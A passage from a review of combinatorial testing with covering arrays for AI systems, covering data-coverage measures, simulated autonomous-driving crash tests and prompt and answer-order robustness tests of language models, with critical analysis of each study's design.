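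All of these experiments treat a combination as either present or absent, although a model may need many examples to learn it. So Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, measured how often each combination appears in the training data. In a pilot study with one public dataset and several older types of model, they found that an uneven spread of combinations could raise or lower performance, so a tester can't assume that evenly balanced combinations are best. Standard measures of a feature's importance didn't predict whether performance would rise or fall, and adding more data didn't always remove the effect.

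### The NIST and Virginia Tech project

NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems CT4AIES* describes a joint project with Virginia Tech that now includes much of this work. The project develops measures of how well data cover the conditions a system may meet, and trains people to use them. Staff from the US cybersecurity agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Pentagon's office for operational testing attended its first workshop in September 2024, and a short course followed in 2025.

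The project's software, *CODEX* (short for Coverage of Data Explorer), is a free Python package that Virginia Tech's National Security Institute publishes under the name vtnsi. The user supplies a table with one row per image or other sample and one column per factor. CODEX lists the missing combinations, counts how often the others occur and calculates SDCC between two datasets. If the user adds a model's results, it can also plot performance for each combination. It can also build balanced test sets and rank unlabelled samples by the missing combinations they would add.

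Lanus, Lee and Freeman imagine a military team whose model was trained in the desert but whose mission is in the Arctic. They propose using the software to help the team decide whether to use the model, switch to another or collect more data first. The answer would depend heavily on the chosen factors. According to vtnsi, the measures are only as helpful as the user's description of the conditions in which the model will work. The width of the bands also matters, because dividing brightness into 30 bands instead of three would leave many more combinations missing from the same images.

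Unlike neuron coverage, SDCC requires no access to the model's internals, which Cody and colleagues consider an advantage for customers who buy a model without rights to its code. But the customer needs the training data, or at least a table of its metadata. Satellite operators routinely record the time and place of each image, but for a large collection of web pages, someone would first have to decide which properties of a text count as factors and then label every page.

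## Do covering arrays find crashes in simulated driving?

In a driving simulator, the tester sets the speeds, positions and weather directly, so nobody has to label them afterwards. Each decision to brake or steer also changes the situation that follows, whereas the steering networks described earlier predicted an angle for one photograph at a time.

NIST's *Autonomous Systems* argues for covering arrays on the grounds that rare combinations of conditions can cause failures. Its example is a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode, which NIST attributes to four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky behind it, the truck's height and its angle to the car. NIST argues that testing all 5-way to 7-way combinations can provide high assurance. The main experiments in simulated driving have used arrays that cover only 2-way and 3-way combinations.

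### From road users to simulator runs

Klück and colleagues tested two automatic emergency braking systems. They built their scenarios from an *ontology*, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain, their properties and the relations between them. Their ontology had four parts: the scenario as a whole, the car under test, the other vehicles and the pedestrians. A scenario could have one to three other vehicles and up to two pedestrians, each with properties such as type, starting speed, target speed and position.

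The value ranges came from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. Its standard tests include a stationary car ahead, a car ahead that brakes, and a child who steps into the road from behind an obstruction. The researchers turned the ontology into simulator runs as follows:

1. An algorithm makes each property of each road user a factor, so the starting speeds of the first and second pedestrians are separate factors.
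2. The algorithm adds constraints. Two road users can't start in the same place, and if a scenario has only one pedestrian, every factor of the second must have the value "NULL".
3. A generator based on IPOG builds the covering array.
4. Scripts convert each row into a scenario file, and the simulator runs it with models of the traffic, the sensors and the car's movement.
5. The oracle checks the *time to collision*, which is how long two road users would take to collide if both kept their course and speed. If it falls to about zero during a run, the run counts as a crash.

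The pairwise array had 978 tests and the 3-way array had 21,418, about 22 times as many. If going to strength 4 multiplied the number by 22 again, it would take about 470,000 simulations. That would be a serious obstacle if testing driving functions requires strength 4, which Klück and colleagues leave open.

### A thousand scenarios, chosen in three ways

For comparison, Klück and colleagues generated ten suites of 978 random tests from the same factors and values. They drew each value at random and removed the tests that broke a constraint.

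They also generated tests with a genetic algorithm. Each search started with 40 random valid scenarios. To fill the next generation, the algorithm repeatedly picked three scenarios at random and kept the one with the lowest time to collision. It then swapped road users between some scenarios and changed some values at random. Six searches of five generations each made one suite of about 1,000 tests, and they produced ten suites for each braking system.

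| Method | Tests per suite | Crashes, system 1 | Crashes, system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (average of ten suites) | 978 | 39 (4%) | 34 (3%) |
| Search (average of ten suites) | about 1,000 | 198 (20%) | 397 (42%) |
| Pairwise array | 978 | 36 (4%) | 77 (8%) |
| 3-way array | 21,418 | 1,851 (9%) | 1,898 (9%) |

With test suites of roughly equal size, search produced by far the most crashes. The pairwise array did no better than random testing on system 1, where the random suites produced between 29 and 52 crashes. On system 2, the array produced 77 crashes, while the highest count from any random suite was 49. The experiment used only one pairwise array, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary from one array to another.

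The genetic algorithm found the most crashes, although its test suites contained only about 75% of all pairs of parameter values on average, compared with 80% for random testing and 100% for the pairwise array. It produces variations on scenarios that have already come close to a crash, so many of the crashes it found may have the same cause.

### Which kinds of crash did each method find?

Klück and colleagues therefore also divided the crashes into five types. One was hitting the vehicle ahead. The other four were front and side collisions with the first or second pedestrian, classified by which side of the pedestrian the car struck. The first pedestrian came from the right, sometimes from behind parked cars, and the second came from the left. In the next two tables, the figures for the random and search suites are each totals over ten suites.

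| Crash type, system 1 | Random (9,780 tests) | Search (9,957) | Pairwise (978) | 3-way (21,418) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| First pedestrian, front | 210 | 1,373 | 12 | 604 |
| First pedestrian, side | 166 | 576 | 18 | 999 |
| Second pedestrian, front | 8 | 9 | 4 | 159 |
| Second pedestrian, side | 2 | 16 | 2 | 87 |

| Crash type, system 2 | Random (9,780 tests) | Search (9,417) | Pairwise (978) | 3-way (21,418) |
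|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | 178 | 3,213 | 57 | 1,356 |
| First pedestrian, front | 55 | 347 | 3 | 122 |
| First pedestrian, side | 108 | 365 | 12 | 96 |
| Second pedestrian, front | 0 | 0 | 1 | 286 |
| Second pedestrian, side | 1 | 42 | 4 | 38 |

Klück and colleagues emphasise that only the 3-way array found all five types in both systems, but it had more than twice as many tests as the ten random suites combined. On system 1, the ten random suites together also found all five types, and one search suite found all five on its own with 1,005 tests.

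On system 1, the pairwise array missed one type of crash, in which the car hits the vehicle ahead. This type was about equally rare in the 3-way array (2 in 21,418 tests) and in random testing (1 in 9,780). The counts are tiny, but they are no evidence that 3-way coverage helped find this crash. The 3-way array may have found it just because it ran more tests. At the random-testing rate, a suite of 978 tests would have had only about a 10% chance of including a crash of this type.

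System 2 provides better evidence for covering arrays. The pairwise array found all five types with 978 tests, while all 20 random and search suites missed front collisions with the second pedestrian. The pairwise array found only one such collision, so a different pairwise array might have found none, but the 3-way array found 286.

### Coverage or a different mix of scenarios?

Those 286 collisions occurred in 1.3% of the 3-way tests. At that rate, the 9,780 random tests would have caused this crash about 130 times. They never caused it, and chance can't explain such a large difference.

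Coverage can't fully explain it either, because guaranteeing that each 3-way combination appears once doesn't account for 286 crashes of one type. The array must also have contained dangerous scenarios of this kind far more often than the random suites did. This can happen because an array, unlike random testing, doesn't give all valid scenarios the same chance of appearing.

The constraints could have caused part of this. If a third vehicle has five properties with four values each, every scenario without that vehicle corresponds to 4^5 = 1,024 scenarios with it. Random tests will almost always include the third vehicle if all valid scenarios are equally likely. A covering array has to combine the smaller number of vehicles with every value of the pedestrians' factors, so it will include many more scenarios without the third vehicle.

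But this probably isn't the whole explanation, because the search suites started with randomly chosen numbers of vehicles and pedestrians and also never produced a front collision with the second pedestrian on system 2. Another possibility is that the generator kept using the same values where several would have worked, so that one dangerous scenario recurred with small changes. Klück and colleagues don't report how often each value or type of scenario appeared in each suite, so neither explanation is confirmed.

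They recommend search during development, when engineers want to find failures quickly, and covering arrays for final assessment. The crash counts support using search during development. The case for using covering arrays in final assessment depends more on the array's known coverage than on the crash counts, because the experiment can't separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the mix of scenarios.

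The results also provide little evidence about learned systems, because Klück and colleagues mention no learned component in either braking system. Their ontology covers only moving road users and leaves out the road layout and traffic infrastructure. They didn't check the simulated crashes against real driving.

### Searching from the worst rows

A tester can combine a covering array with a search, as Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues did in Sim-ATAV, a tool described in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018). The system they tested used a neural network, SqueezeDet, to find cars and pedestrians in camera images, and a simple hand-written controller that braked or steered to avoid them.

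In the test scenario, a pedestrian steps out between parked cars, walks across the road and turns back. There were 16 factors:

- the colours of five cars and of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers (seven factors with five values each)
- the models of the five cars (five values each)
- fog (present or absent)
- the starting position of the car under test, the position of one other car and the pedestrian's speed (four values each)

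These give 31.25 billion combinations, but a pairwise array of 47 tests covers all 2,562 pairs.

Tuncali and colleagues gave each simulation a *robustness* score, which measures how far the car was from breaking a rule. For the rule against collisions, the score is positive if the car hits nothing and negative if it crashes, with fast crashes scoring lowest. The controller was so simple that crashes were easy to find, so they looked instead for borderline cases with scores near zero, where the car barely avoided a crash or hit something at very low speed.

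They compared three methods, each with 20 trials of 200 simulations:

1. Draw all 200 tests at random.
2. Run the 47 rows of the array, then take the row with the score closest to zero. Keep its colours, car models and fog setting, and try random values for the two positions and the walking speed. After at most 50 simulations, move on to the next-best row.
3. Do the same, but choose the new values by *simulated annealing*, a search that makes random changes, keeps improvements and occasionally accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck.

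On average, the third method came closest to a score of zero, followed by the second. This is good evidence for concentrating on promising scenarios after a first round of tests, but weaker evidence for covering arrays. The random baseline had no second stage, and no method started with 47 random tests and then searched from the best of those, so the second stage alone could explain the improvement.

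### Does the search add many failures?

In a follow-up, *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), the group counted failures. The scenario was again a pedestrian crossing near parked cars, with the camera as the only sensor. The array covered all three-way combinations of values for the four factors the researchers considered most important for avoiding a collision: the car's speed, its position in the lane, the pedestrian's speed and the model of the nearest parked car. For the other factors, mainly colours, it covered pairs of values. This *mixed-strength* array had 195 tests.

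For each of three rules, the researchers then ran up to 300 more simulations, starting from the rows that had come closest to failing:

| Rule | Failures in the array's 195 tests | Further failures from search |
|---|---|---|
| Don't collide with anything | 67 | 5 |
| Detect a visible obstacle within a set time | 65 | 8 |
| Don't collide shortly after a detection or location error | 67 | 12 |

The array found most of the failures, but that doesn't show it was a better method than the search. The search started only from tests that had passed, after the array had already found the easier failures. For the first rule, the search found five extra failures from just seven starting rows. Without a random baseline, it's also unclear whether 195 random tests would have failed less often.

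The third rule helps show whether the neural network was involved. Only a run with a collision can break it, and it has as many failures as the first rule, so all 67 crashes must have followed soon after the system failed to detect an object or misjudged its position. The researchers caution that this timing suggests a link but does not prove that the error caused the crash.

Speed may also have contributed by making some crashes hard to avoid even with perfect detection. The scenario was timed so that the car was 1.4 seconds away when the pedestrian was directly in front of it. At the highest speed, 30 m/s, the car would be 42 metres away, but it would need about 56 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s².

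The paper also gives an example of an interaction inside the detector. When the car and the pedestrian's trousers were both white, the detector missed the car but found the pedestrian. With a different model of car in the same colours, it found the car but missed the pedestrian, so colour alone did not determine which one it missed. This supports testing combinations, although the evidence is only a handful of hand-picked images.

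### Adding a car that is likely to cause trouble

*ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) uses a covering array only to choose broad types of scenario, such as a left turn at a T-junction on a rainy day, without exact speeds or positions. At each step, an optimisation program picks the valid type that adds the most new pairs. The tool then finds a suitable place on the map and fills in the details at random.

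In the second stage, the tool records the path of the car under test and picks a point on it, such as where the car changes lanes. It then adds another vehicle, placed so that both should reach that point at about the same time. If the new vehicle arrives too early or too late, the tool changes that vehicle's starting position and tries again.

Li and colleagues tested Apollo 6.0, a version of Baidu's self-driving software. They generated 15 types of scenario and ran each in three versions:

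| Scenarios | Runs | Collisions or near-collisions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 15 types | 45 | 5 | 11% |
| With changes such as an added vehicle | 273 | 130 | 48% |

The second stage greatly increased the number of dangerous situations. But the tool places the new vehicle to cause a collision, so a human driver might not have avoided all 130 either. Li and colleagues also found problems easier to blame on the software, such as running red lights despite having enough room to stop and failing to make simple right turns.

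ComOpT won first place among more than 110 teams in a 2021 testing competition, which is evidence that the whole tool works well. The win doesn't show how much the covering array contributed, since Li and colleagues didn't try the second stage on randomly chosen types of scenario. They also focused on planning and control, so the results provide little evidence about failures in learned perception. Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues similarly propose using combinatorial methods for partly specified scenarios and sampling for the remaining parameters.

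### Four learned driving agents

More recent systems use machine learning for planning as well as perception. *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, 2025) tested four of these systems in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. All four had ranked in the top six of a public CARLA competition. They used learned models to interpret sensor data and plan a path, and conventional controllers to follow it.

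Goyal and colleagues tested driving agents on a motorway with two other cars. They divided the space around the car under test into a three-by-three grid, with that car in the middle. A scenario specified which cells the other two cars occupied at one moment and at a later one. Each of these four positions could be any of the eight free cells, which gives 8^4 = 4,096 combinations. The researchers chose 144 of these themselves instead of building a covering array. They ran each in four weather conditions and from three starting positions, for a total of 1,728 runs per agent.

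| Agent | Runs that followed the planned scenario | Crashes into a car ahead | Crashes in runs that followed the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 816 | 253 | 81 |
| TCP | 235 | 19 | 1 |
| TF++ WP Ensemble | 610 | 228 | 85 |
| LAV | 231 | 222 | 18 |

The second column shows that even with the best agent, more than half of the runs never reached the planned positions. This is a problem for any covering array whose factors describe events during the drive. The grid moves with the car under test, so if that car drives faster or slower than expected, the other cars end up in different cells. LAV also sometimes changed lanes unexpectedly at the start. Even when Goyal and colleagues counted a scenario as covered if any of its 12 runs followed the plan, the agents covered only 35 to 90 of the 144 scenarios.

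The simulations can therefore miss some pairs even when the table contains every pair. This isn't a problem for factors the tester controls, such as weather or starting speed. But the tester has to measure coverage of later positions from the recorded runs and add tests for the combinations that never occurred.

The oracle also affects which agent looks safest. TCP had only 19 crashes, but it stopped whenever another car approached in the next lane, and it failed to reach its destination in 1,020 runs. This behaviour would have scored very well under an oracle that checked only for crashes.

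The other cars' starting position had a much clearer effect on crashes than weather. For TF++, 195 of the 228 crashes occurred when the other cars started four metres behind it, which led them to cut in more closely. The same starting position accounted for 160 of Interfuser's 253 crashes. Testing starting position alone would have revealed much of the pattern, but some failures depended on a combination of factors. In one scenario, Interfuser crashed on a rainy night but not in the other three weather conditions.

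### Coverage as a requirement

Several recent proposals use combinatorial coverage to decide when a set of driving tests is good enough. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a minimum set of scenarios that includes a covering array of strength 2 or 3 over the most influential factors, plus cases at the limits of those factors' ranges. It treats each scenario's result as probabilistic and recommends confidence intervals for success rates. This fits learned systems better than assuming that a combination always or never fails.

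*WM-Cov* (2026) deals with simulators built in the style of world models, which are learned models that predict how a scene will develop. It scores a set of tests by

coverage = α × (weighted average coverage of single factors) + (1 − α) × (coverage of selected pairs),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the two. Its factors include the driving conditions and the interaction between road users, but also the behaviour and type of failure that result. That differs from ordinary t-way coverage, which depends only on inputs. A very safe car could receive a low score simply because it rarely fails, so the score can't be read as a measure of how thoroughly the tester varied the conditions.

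Other methods can also cover continuous ranges such as speed and distance. In *Full Coverage Testing Method for Automated Driving System* (2025), combinatorial testing covered 86.5% of the space of scenario parameters, compared with 84.3% for random sampling and 100% for the paper's own method. These figures don't measure how many crashes each method finds.

The industry has not settled on a target either. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research on testing autonomous driving systems, found only one study on how complete testing should be. The questions it leaves open include how to quantify coverage, how much is realistically achievable and what the target should be.

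## What have covering arrays found in language models?

To build a covering array for prompts, the tester first has to decide which parts of the text may change and what may replace them, whereas a driving simulator already has settings such as speed and position. Researchers have varied single words, whole instructions, the details of programming problems and the order of answer options.

### Synonyms

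*Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing* (Garn, Kampel and Leithner, 2023) treats each word of a sentence as a factor and its synonyms as the values. If four words of a question have three possible wordings each, there are 81 possible sentences, and nine of them are enough to cover every pair of wordings. Garn and colleagues used this method to test T5 and LLaMA on BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions with known answers. They took BoolQ's answer to the original question as the correct answer to each reworded version, assuming that synonyms don't change the meaning.

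*Using Combinatorial Testing for Prompt Engineering of LLMs in Medicine* (Perko, Nica and Wotawa, 2024) found that the models answered the reworded questions about as accurately as the originals. This is only weak evidence that wording doesn't matter, because a stable average can hide changes in individual answers, and a model that guesses gets about half of all yes/no questions right however they are worded.

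The assumption that swapping synonyms preserves meaning is also doubtful. "Operate" can replace "run" in "run a company" but not in "run a red light". A model may fail a test about operating a red light because the question no longer makes sense. A constraint can exclude that combination, but only after someone notices the problem.

### Instructions in a medical prompt

Perko and colleagues varied whole phrases, using four factors:

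| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Introduction | none, "list of symptoms", "symptoms", "high-level overview of symptoms" |
| Diagnosis requested | unspecified, probable, differential, emergency, three most likely, ten most likely |
| Patient context | none, age and gender |
| Form of the answer | unspecified, concise, detailed, under 100 words |

These give 192 prompts, and 24 tests cover every pair. That is the fewest possible, because the six kinds of diagnosis and four forms of answer make 24 pairs, and each test covers only one of them. Perko and colleagues attached each prompt to the same description of a woman with a firm, painless breast lump and fluid discharge, and sent both to GPT-4o.

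Their oracle was an online symptom checker from NetDoktor, which medical professionals maintain. It gave three possible diagnoses: breast cancer, a cyst, and mastopathy (a benign change in breast tissue). Each GPT-4o answer scored one point for each of these diagnoses it included. One answer scored three points, 15 scored two, and eight scored one.

Perko and colleagues conclude that the output depends strongly on the prompt. Sorting their scores by the kind of diagnosis requested shows that much of the difference comes from this one factor:

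| Diagnosis requested | Scores in the four tests |
|---|---|
| Ten most likely | 2, 2, 3, 2 |
| Unspecified | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Differential | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Probable | 1, 2, 2, 1 |
| Emergency | 1, 2, 1, 2 |
| Three most likely | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The score partly measures how many diagnoses an answer lists. A list of ten has more chances to include the expected three, and an answer that names one probable diagnosis can't score more than one point. A doctor might also consider a low-scoring answer reasonable, since the symptom checker's three suggestions aren't the only defensible ones.

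The array exposed one failure that can be identified without medical judgement. Six prompts set a 100-word limit, and Perko and colleagues report that one answer exceeded it. The prompt for that answer also asked for ten diagnoses, which may conflict with the word limit, although a single answer could also have run over by chance.

All these results concern one patient. Perko and colleagues calculate that running the 24 prompts on each of the 134,530 cases in a public medical dataset would take 3.2 million queries and cost about $26,000 at GPT-4o's prices at the time. Running all 192 prompts on each case would cost about $206,000.

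### Rewritten programming problems

Bradbury and More (2024), in *Addressing Data Leakage in HumanEval Using Combinatorial Test Design*, aimed instead to reduce the effect of memorisation on test scores. HumanEval is a public set of 164 programming problems, and a model may score well on it because the problems and solutions were in its training data. Rewriting the problems could show how well the model does on ones it hasn't memorised.

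One HumanEval problem is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. Bradbury and More turned it into a template with three blanks. The list can contain "numbers", "float values" or "measurements", the limit can be a "threshold", "minimum distance" or "tolerance", and the items can be "values", "elements" or "data points". This gives 27 versions of the task.

They did this for ten problems and built five test sets, each with a different version of every problem. The oracle was a set of handwritten test cases that ran the model's code, which is much more reliable than comparing text. Scores are the share of test cases passed, averaged over five runs:

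| Model | Original problems | Average of the five sets | Lowest set | Highest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80.0% | 75.9% | 65.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 85.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.5% | 86.2% | 72.2% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 93.7% | 79.7% | 75.0% | 90.0% |

All four models did worse on average on the rewritten problems. Bradbury and More consider leakage the likely reason, though they call the results inconclusive. One reason for doubt is that, for every model, the gap between the lowest and highest scores on the rewritten sets is larger than the average drop from the original. The versions were supposed to be equally difficult but evidently weren't, and the original wording may be clearer than most of the rewrites. Rewriting problems too new to be in any training data would show how much the rewriting itself lowers scores.

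The five versions of a problem also can't cover every pair of wordings. The template above has 27 pairs and each version contains three, so five versions cover at most 15 pairs, and covering all 27 takes nine versions.

### Six orderings of four answers

Reordering the answers to a multiple-choice question leaves the words the same, so it avoids the problem of meaning. Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues tested reordering with a sequence covering array in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (2025). Some of the team had worked on the steering tests and the measures of training data.

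Four options, A to D, have 24 possible orderings. The array uses six of them, and any three options appear in every possible order among themselves. The table shows the order of each set of three:

| Ordering | A, B, C | A, B, D | A, C, D | B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBC | ABC | ADB | ADC | DBC |
| BACD | BAC | BAD | ACD | BCD |
| BDCA | BCA | BDA | DCA | BDC |
| CABD | CAB | ABD | CAD | CBD |
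| CDBA | CBA | DBA | CDA | CDB |
| DACB | ACB | DAB | DAC | DCB |

Each of the last four columns contains all six possible orders once, so the array contains all 24 ordered triples exactly once. No smaller array could contain them all, because each ordering contains only four triples.

This guarantee covers only the relative order of the options, so some options never appear in some positions. In the six orderings, A and D never come third, and B and C never come second. Including the original order, ABCD, adds only B in second place. If a model tends to avoid the third option, these tests never show how it answers when the correct option is A or D and comes third.

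A *Latin square* covers positions instead. The four orderings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC put each option in each position once, but they contain only 12 of the 24 ordered triples. Putting every two options in every possible pair of positions takes at least 12 orderings.

### How often did the answers change?

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions. The model answered each question in its original order and in the six orderings from the array, and it could reply only with a letter. A question counted as unstable if the model chose a different answer in any of the six, whether or not its original answer was right.

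| Subject | Questions | Accuracy, original order | Answer changed at least once | Changed in three or more of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 234 | 88% | 21% | 10% |
| US Foreign Policy | 100 | 86% | 29% | 13% |
| Geography | 198 | 83% | 30% | 14% |
| Prehistory | 324 | 73% | 45% | 26% |
| Philosophy | 311 | 72% | 50% | 25% |
| Business Ethics | 100 | 63% | 63% | 39% |
| College Computer Science | 98 | 54% | 79% | 51% |
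| Algebra | 100 | 21% | 98% | 85% |

In total, 678 of 1,465 questions (46%) were unstable. The share rises steadily as accuracy falls, which suggests that order matters most when the model doesn't know the answer. In Algebra, the model's accuracy was below the 25% expected from guessing. A model guessing at random would choose the same option in all seven orderings only once in 4,096 questions, so the 98% for Algebra probably reflects the model's ability in algebra more than its sensitivity to order.

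In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) found a similar pattern in Laya, a small model that chooses between listed options. They divided 951 questions into three groups by the probability Laya assigned to its answer. Reordering the options changed the answer for 54% of the questions in the lowest-probability group and 8% in the highest-probability group.

### Would six random orderings have worked as well?

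For four subjects, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also ran the other possible orderings. The array found 78% of the unstable questions in US Foreign Policy, 88% in College Computer Science, 90% in Business Ethics and 100% in Algebra. It needed six extra queries per question, compared with 23 for testing every ordering.

They had no baseline of six random orderings, so these percentages don't show that the array's design helped. Suppose that a question's answer changes in j of the 23 other orderings. Six different orderings chosen at random would detect this with probability

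1 − C(23 − j, 6) / C(23, 6).

The chance is 26% if the answer changes in only one ordering, 62% if it changes in three, 88% if it changes in six and over 99% if it changes in 12. For many of the unstable questions, the answer changed often. In US Foreign Policy, for example, the array found 29 unstable questions, and the answers to 13 of them changed in at least half of its tests. Random orderings would catch nearly all such questions, so they might well have found a similar share overall.

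A result from Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, also suggests that this particular array isn't necessary. They gave 300 MMLU questions to Kev 9B, a model built to choose between options. Across four orderings from a Latin square, the model got 34.7% of the questions wrong at least once. Across all 24 orderings, this rose to 39.0%, so the four orderings identified 89% of the questions that the model ever got wrong. The 89% isn't directly comparable with the earlier percentages, because it includes questions that the model always got wrong, which any ordering would have identified.

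Some of the changes may have been random rather than caused by the order. Chandrasekaran and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes gave different answers to the same question in the same order. If each answer had a 4% chance of changing at random, 22% of questions would look unstable after six tests, about as many as in Marketing.

But random changes spread evenly over all questions can't explain everything. In US Foreign Policy, a rate of change high enough to make 29 questions unstable in six tests would make about 73 unstable in 23 tests. Only about 37 were unstable across the full set of orderings, so the changes were concentrated in certain questions. These could still be questions on which the model's answer varies even when the order stays the same. Asking each question seven times in its original order would have shown how many there were. To allow for such variation, Chandrasekaran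 and colleagues propose studying arrays with a higher index.

### Are newer models still sensitive to order?

GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested four other models on 1,140 MMLU questions and 1,172 school science questions from a set called ARC-Challenge. They used the four rotations of the answer options and counted the questions on which the answer changed:

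| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU answers changed | ARC accuracy | ARC answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 20% | 96% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 23% | 95% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 31% | 89% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 55% | 77% | 30% |

Again, the answers changed more often where accuracy was lower. Telling the model to reason before answering reduced the changes on MMLU from 20% to 13% for GPT-4.1 mini, but made no clear difference for the other three. The models were set to choose the most probable next word, which should limit random variation, but Hanna and Feng warn that answers from models running on a company's servers can still vary between runs. All four models are small, so the results don't show how sensitive the largest current models are.

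Liu and colleagues tested ten *decision models*, which choose from a list in a single step without writing any text. Other software uses them for tasks such as selecting an AI agent's next tool. Jev, a commercial model, had the highest average accuracy on MMLU, at 91.8%. It answered 90.1% of the questions correctly in all four tested orderings of the answer options, so order hardly mattered. On harder questions with up to ten options, its average accuracy was 81.3%, but it answered only 69.8% correctly in every ordering tested.

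The order of the options mattered more in longer lists. OpenAI's Decisions API had to identify what a customer wanted from a list of possible requests. With four options, the share of questions it got right in every ordering tested was 2.1 percentage points below its average accuracy. With 151 options, its average accuracy was 85.6%, but it got only 37.8% of the questions right in every ordering tested.

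Part of this drop comes from the method. Liu and colleagues used as many orderings as there were options, so the model had four chances to make a mistake on the short list and 151 on the long one. Any two of the 151 orderings gave different answers only 13.5% of the time.

Sequence covering arrays could also save the most work on long lists. A list and its reverse put any two options in both orders. For three options, the counting argument for random rows also limits how many orderings are needed to cover every order. A random ordering contains a given ordered triple with probability 1/6, and 151 options have about 3.4 million ordered triples, so some set of 83 orderings must contain them all. Chandrasekaran and colleagues left questions with five or more options to future work.

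Developers can also remove sensitivity to option order instead of testing for it. Liu and colleagues changed a decision model so that it processed each option without access to the others. Order then had no effect on its answers, and average accuracy fell by only 1.1 percentage points without retraining. Khan and L retrained Laya on questions with shuffled options, which cut the share of unstable questions from 25.8% to 7.2%. The same training without shuffling left 11.4% unstable, so shuffling accounted for about 4 points of the improvement.

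### Who decides whether an answer is wrong?

Multiple-choice questions make the oracle simple. Chandrasekaran and colleagues only compared the model's choices with one another, so they didn't need the correct answers. However, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time passes this kind of test.

Most uses of language models involve open-ended answers, which can word the same fact in many ways. An experiment by Hanna and Feng shows how much the result can depend on the oracle. They had each model answer the MMLU questions in its own words, without seeing the options, and then matched each answer to an option in two ways. In the first, they asked the same model which option fitted best. In the second, they looked for identical or similar text.

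| Model | Accuracy, matched by the model | Accuracy, matched by text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 37% |

The answers were identical in both columns, so the choice of oracle alone changed the measured accuracy by 22 to 38 percentage points. Text similarity found no match for 14% to 20% of the answers, which then counted as wrong.

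The higher figures may not be more accurate, because the model had access to the question and the options while matching and may have picked the correct option even when its original answer was poor. The order of the options also affected its choices. When Hanna and Feng rotated the options and repeated only the matching step, GPT-4.1 mini changed its choice on 13% of the questions and Llama on 49%. If a tester used such a model to judge the rows of a covering array, some of the recorded failures would be errors in the judging.

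A tester can reduce this problem by checking narrower requirements. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for testing prompts that are part of a larger program. A language model lists the prompt's rules for the output, such as "return only the part of speech tag", and writes inputs that might lead to violations. A language model then judges whether each output follows the rules. In one example, GPT-3.5 often put "Output:" before the tag, which could break the program that reads it.

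Ordinary code can check a rule like this, or the 100-word limit in the medical prompts, without a judge. But an answer can follow every rule and still be wrong, and Sharma and colleagues say their tool checks outputs for compliance with the prompt, not for correctness.

### System prompts, agents and tools

Chandrasekaran and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had applied combinatorial testing to language models, those by Garn and Perko. Very little work has tested these models as companies now use them. No published study appears to have used a covering array to vary *system prompts* (a developer's standing instructions to a model), AI agents' settings or the tools agents can use. The closest recent work is Wan and Wang's experiment with questions about pictures. PromptPex tests prompts used in software, but without covering arrays.

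Agent settings would suit the method better than synonyms do, because a developer can switch web access, memory or a confirmation step on or off without changing the meaning of the task. For ten such switches, six configurations are enough to cover every pair of settings, though the developer would still have to run each configuration repeatedly and on many tasks.

An agent's earlier steps affect which file it opens or which tool it calls next, so the tester would have to measure coverage of these events from records of what the agent did, as with the positions of the simulated cars.

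## With the same number of tests, do covering arrays find more than random or guided search?

Several of the experiments so far, including those on steering, answer order and pedestrian crossings, did not compare their tests with the same number of random tests. Without that comparison, a large number of failures may reflect a weak model rather than well-chosen tests. We can calculate some of what a fair comparison should find.

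### How much can an array gain over random tests?

Two factors with five values each form 25 pairs. A random test contains a given pair with probability 1/25, so 25 random tests contain it at least once with probability

1 − (24/25)^25 ≈ 64%.

A pairwise array of 25 rows contains all 25 pairs of values for these two factors. If one pair always causes a failure, the array is certain to find it, while 25 random tests have a 64% chance. Covering all 25 pairs would take about 95 random tests on average.

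A covering array of strength t is at most 1.6 times as likely as the same number of random tests to contain a given t-way combination, if there are no constraints and the random tests choose every value with equal probability. The array needs at least as many rows as there are combinations of values for any t factors. That many random tests contain a given combination with a probability of at least 63% (1 − 1/e), and the array raises this to 100%.

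The gain shrinks quickly if the combination causes a failure only some of the time. The next table again uses two five-valued factors and 25 tests, and assumes that each test uses a different base input:

| How often the pair causes a failure | Chance of a failure, array | Chance of a failure, random |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% | 9.5% |

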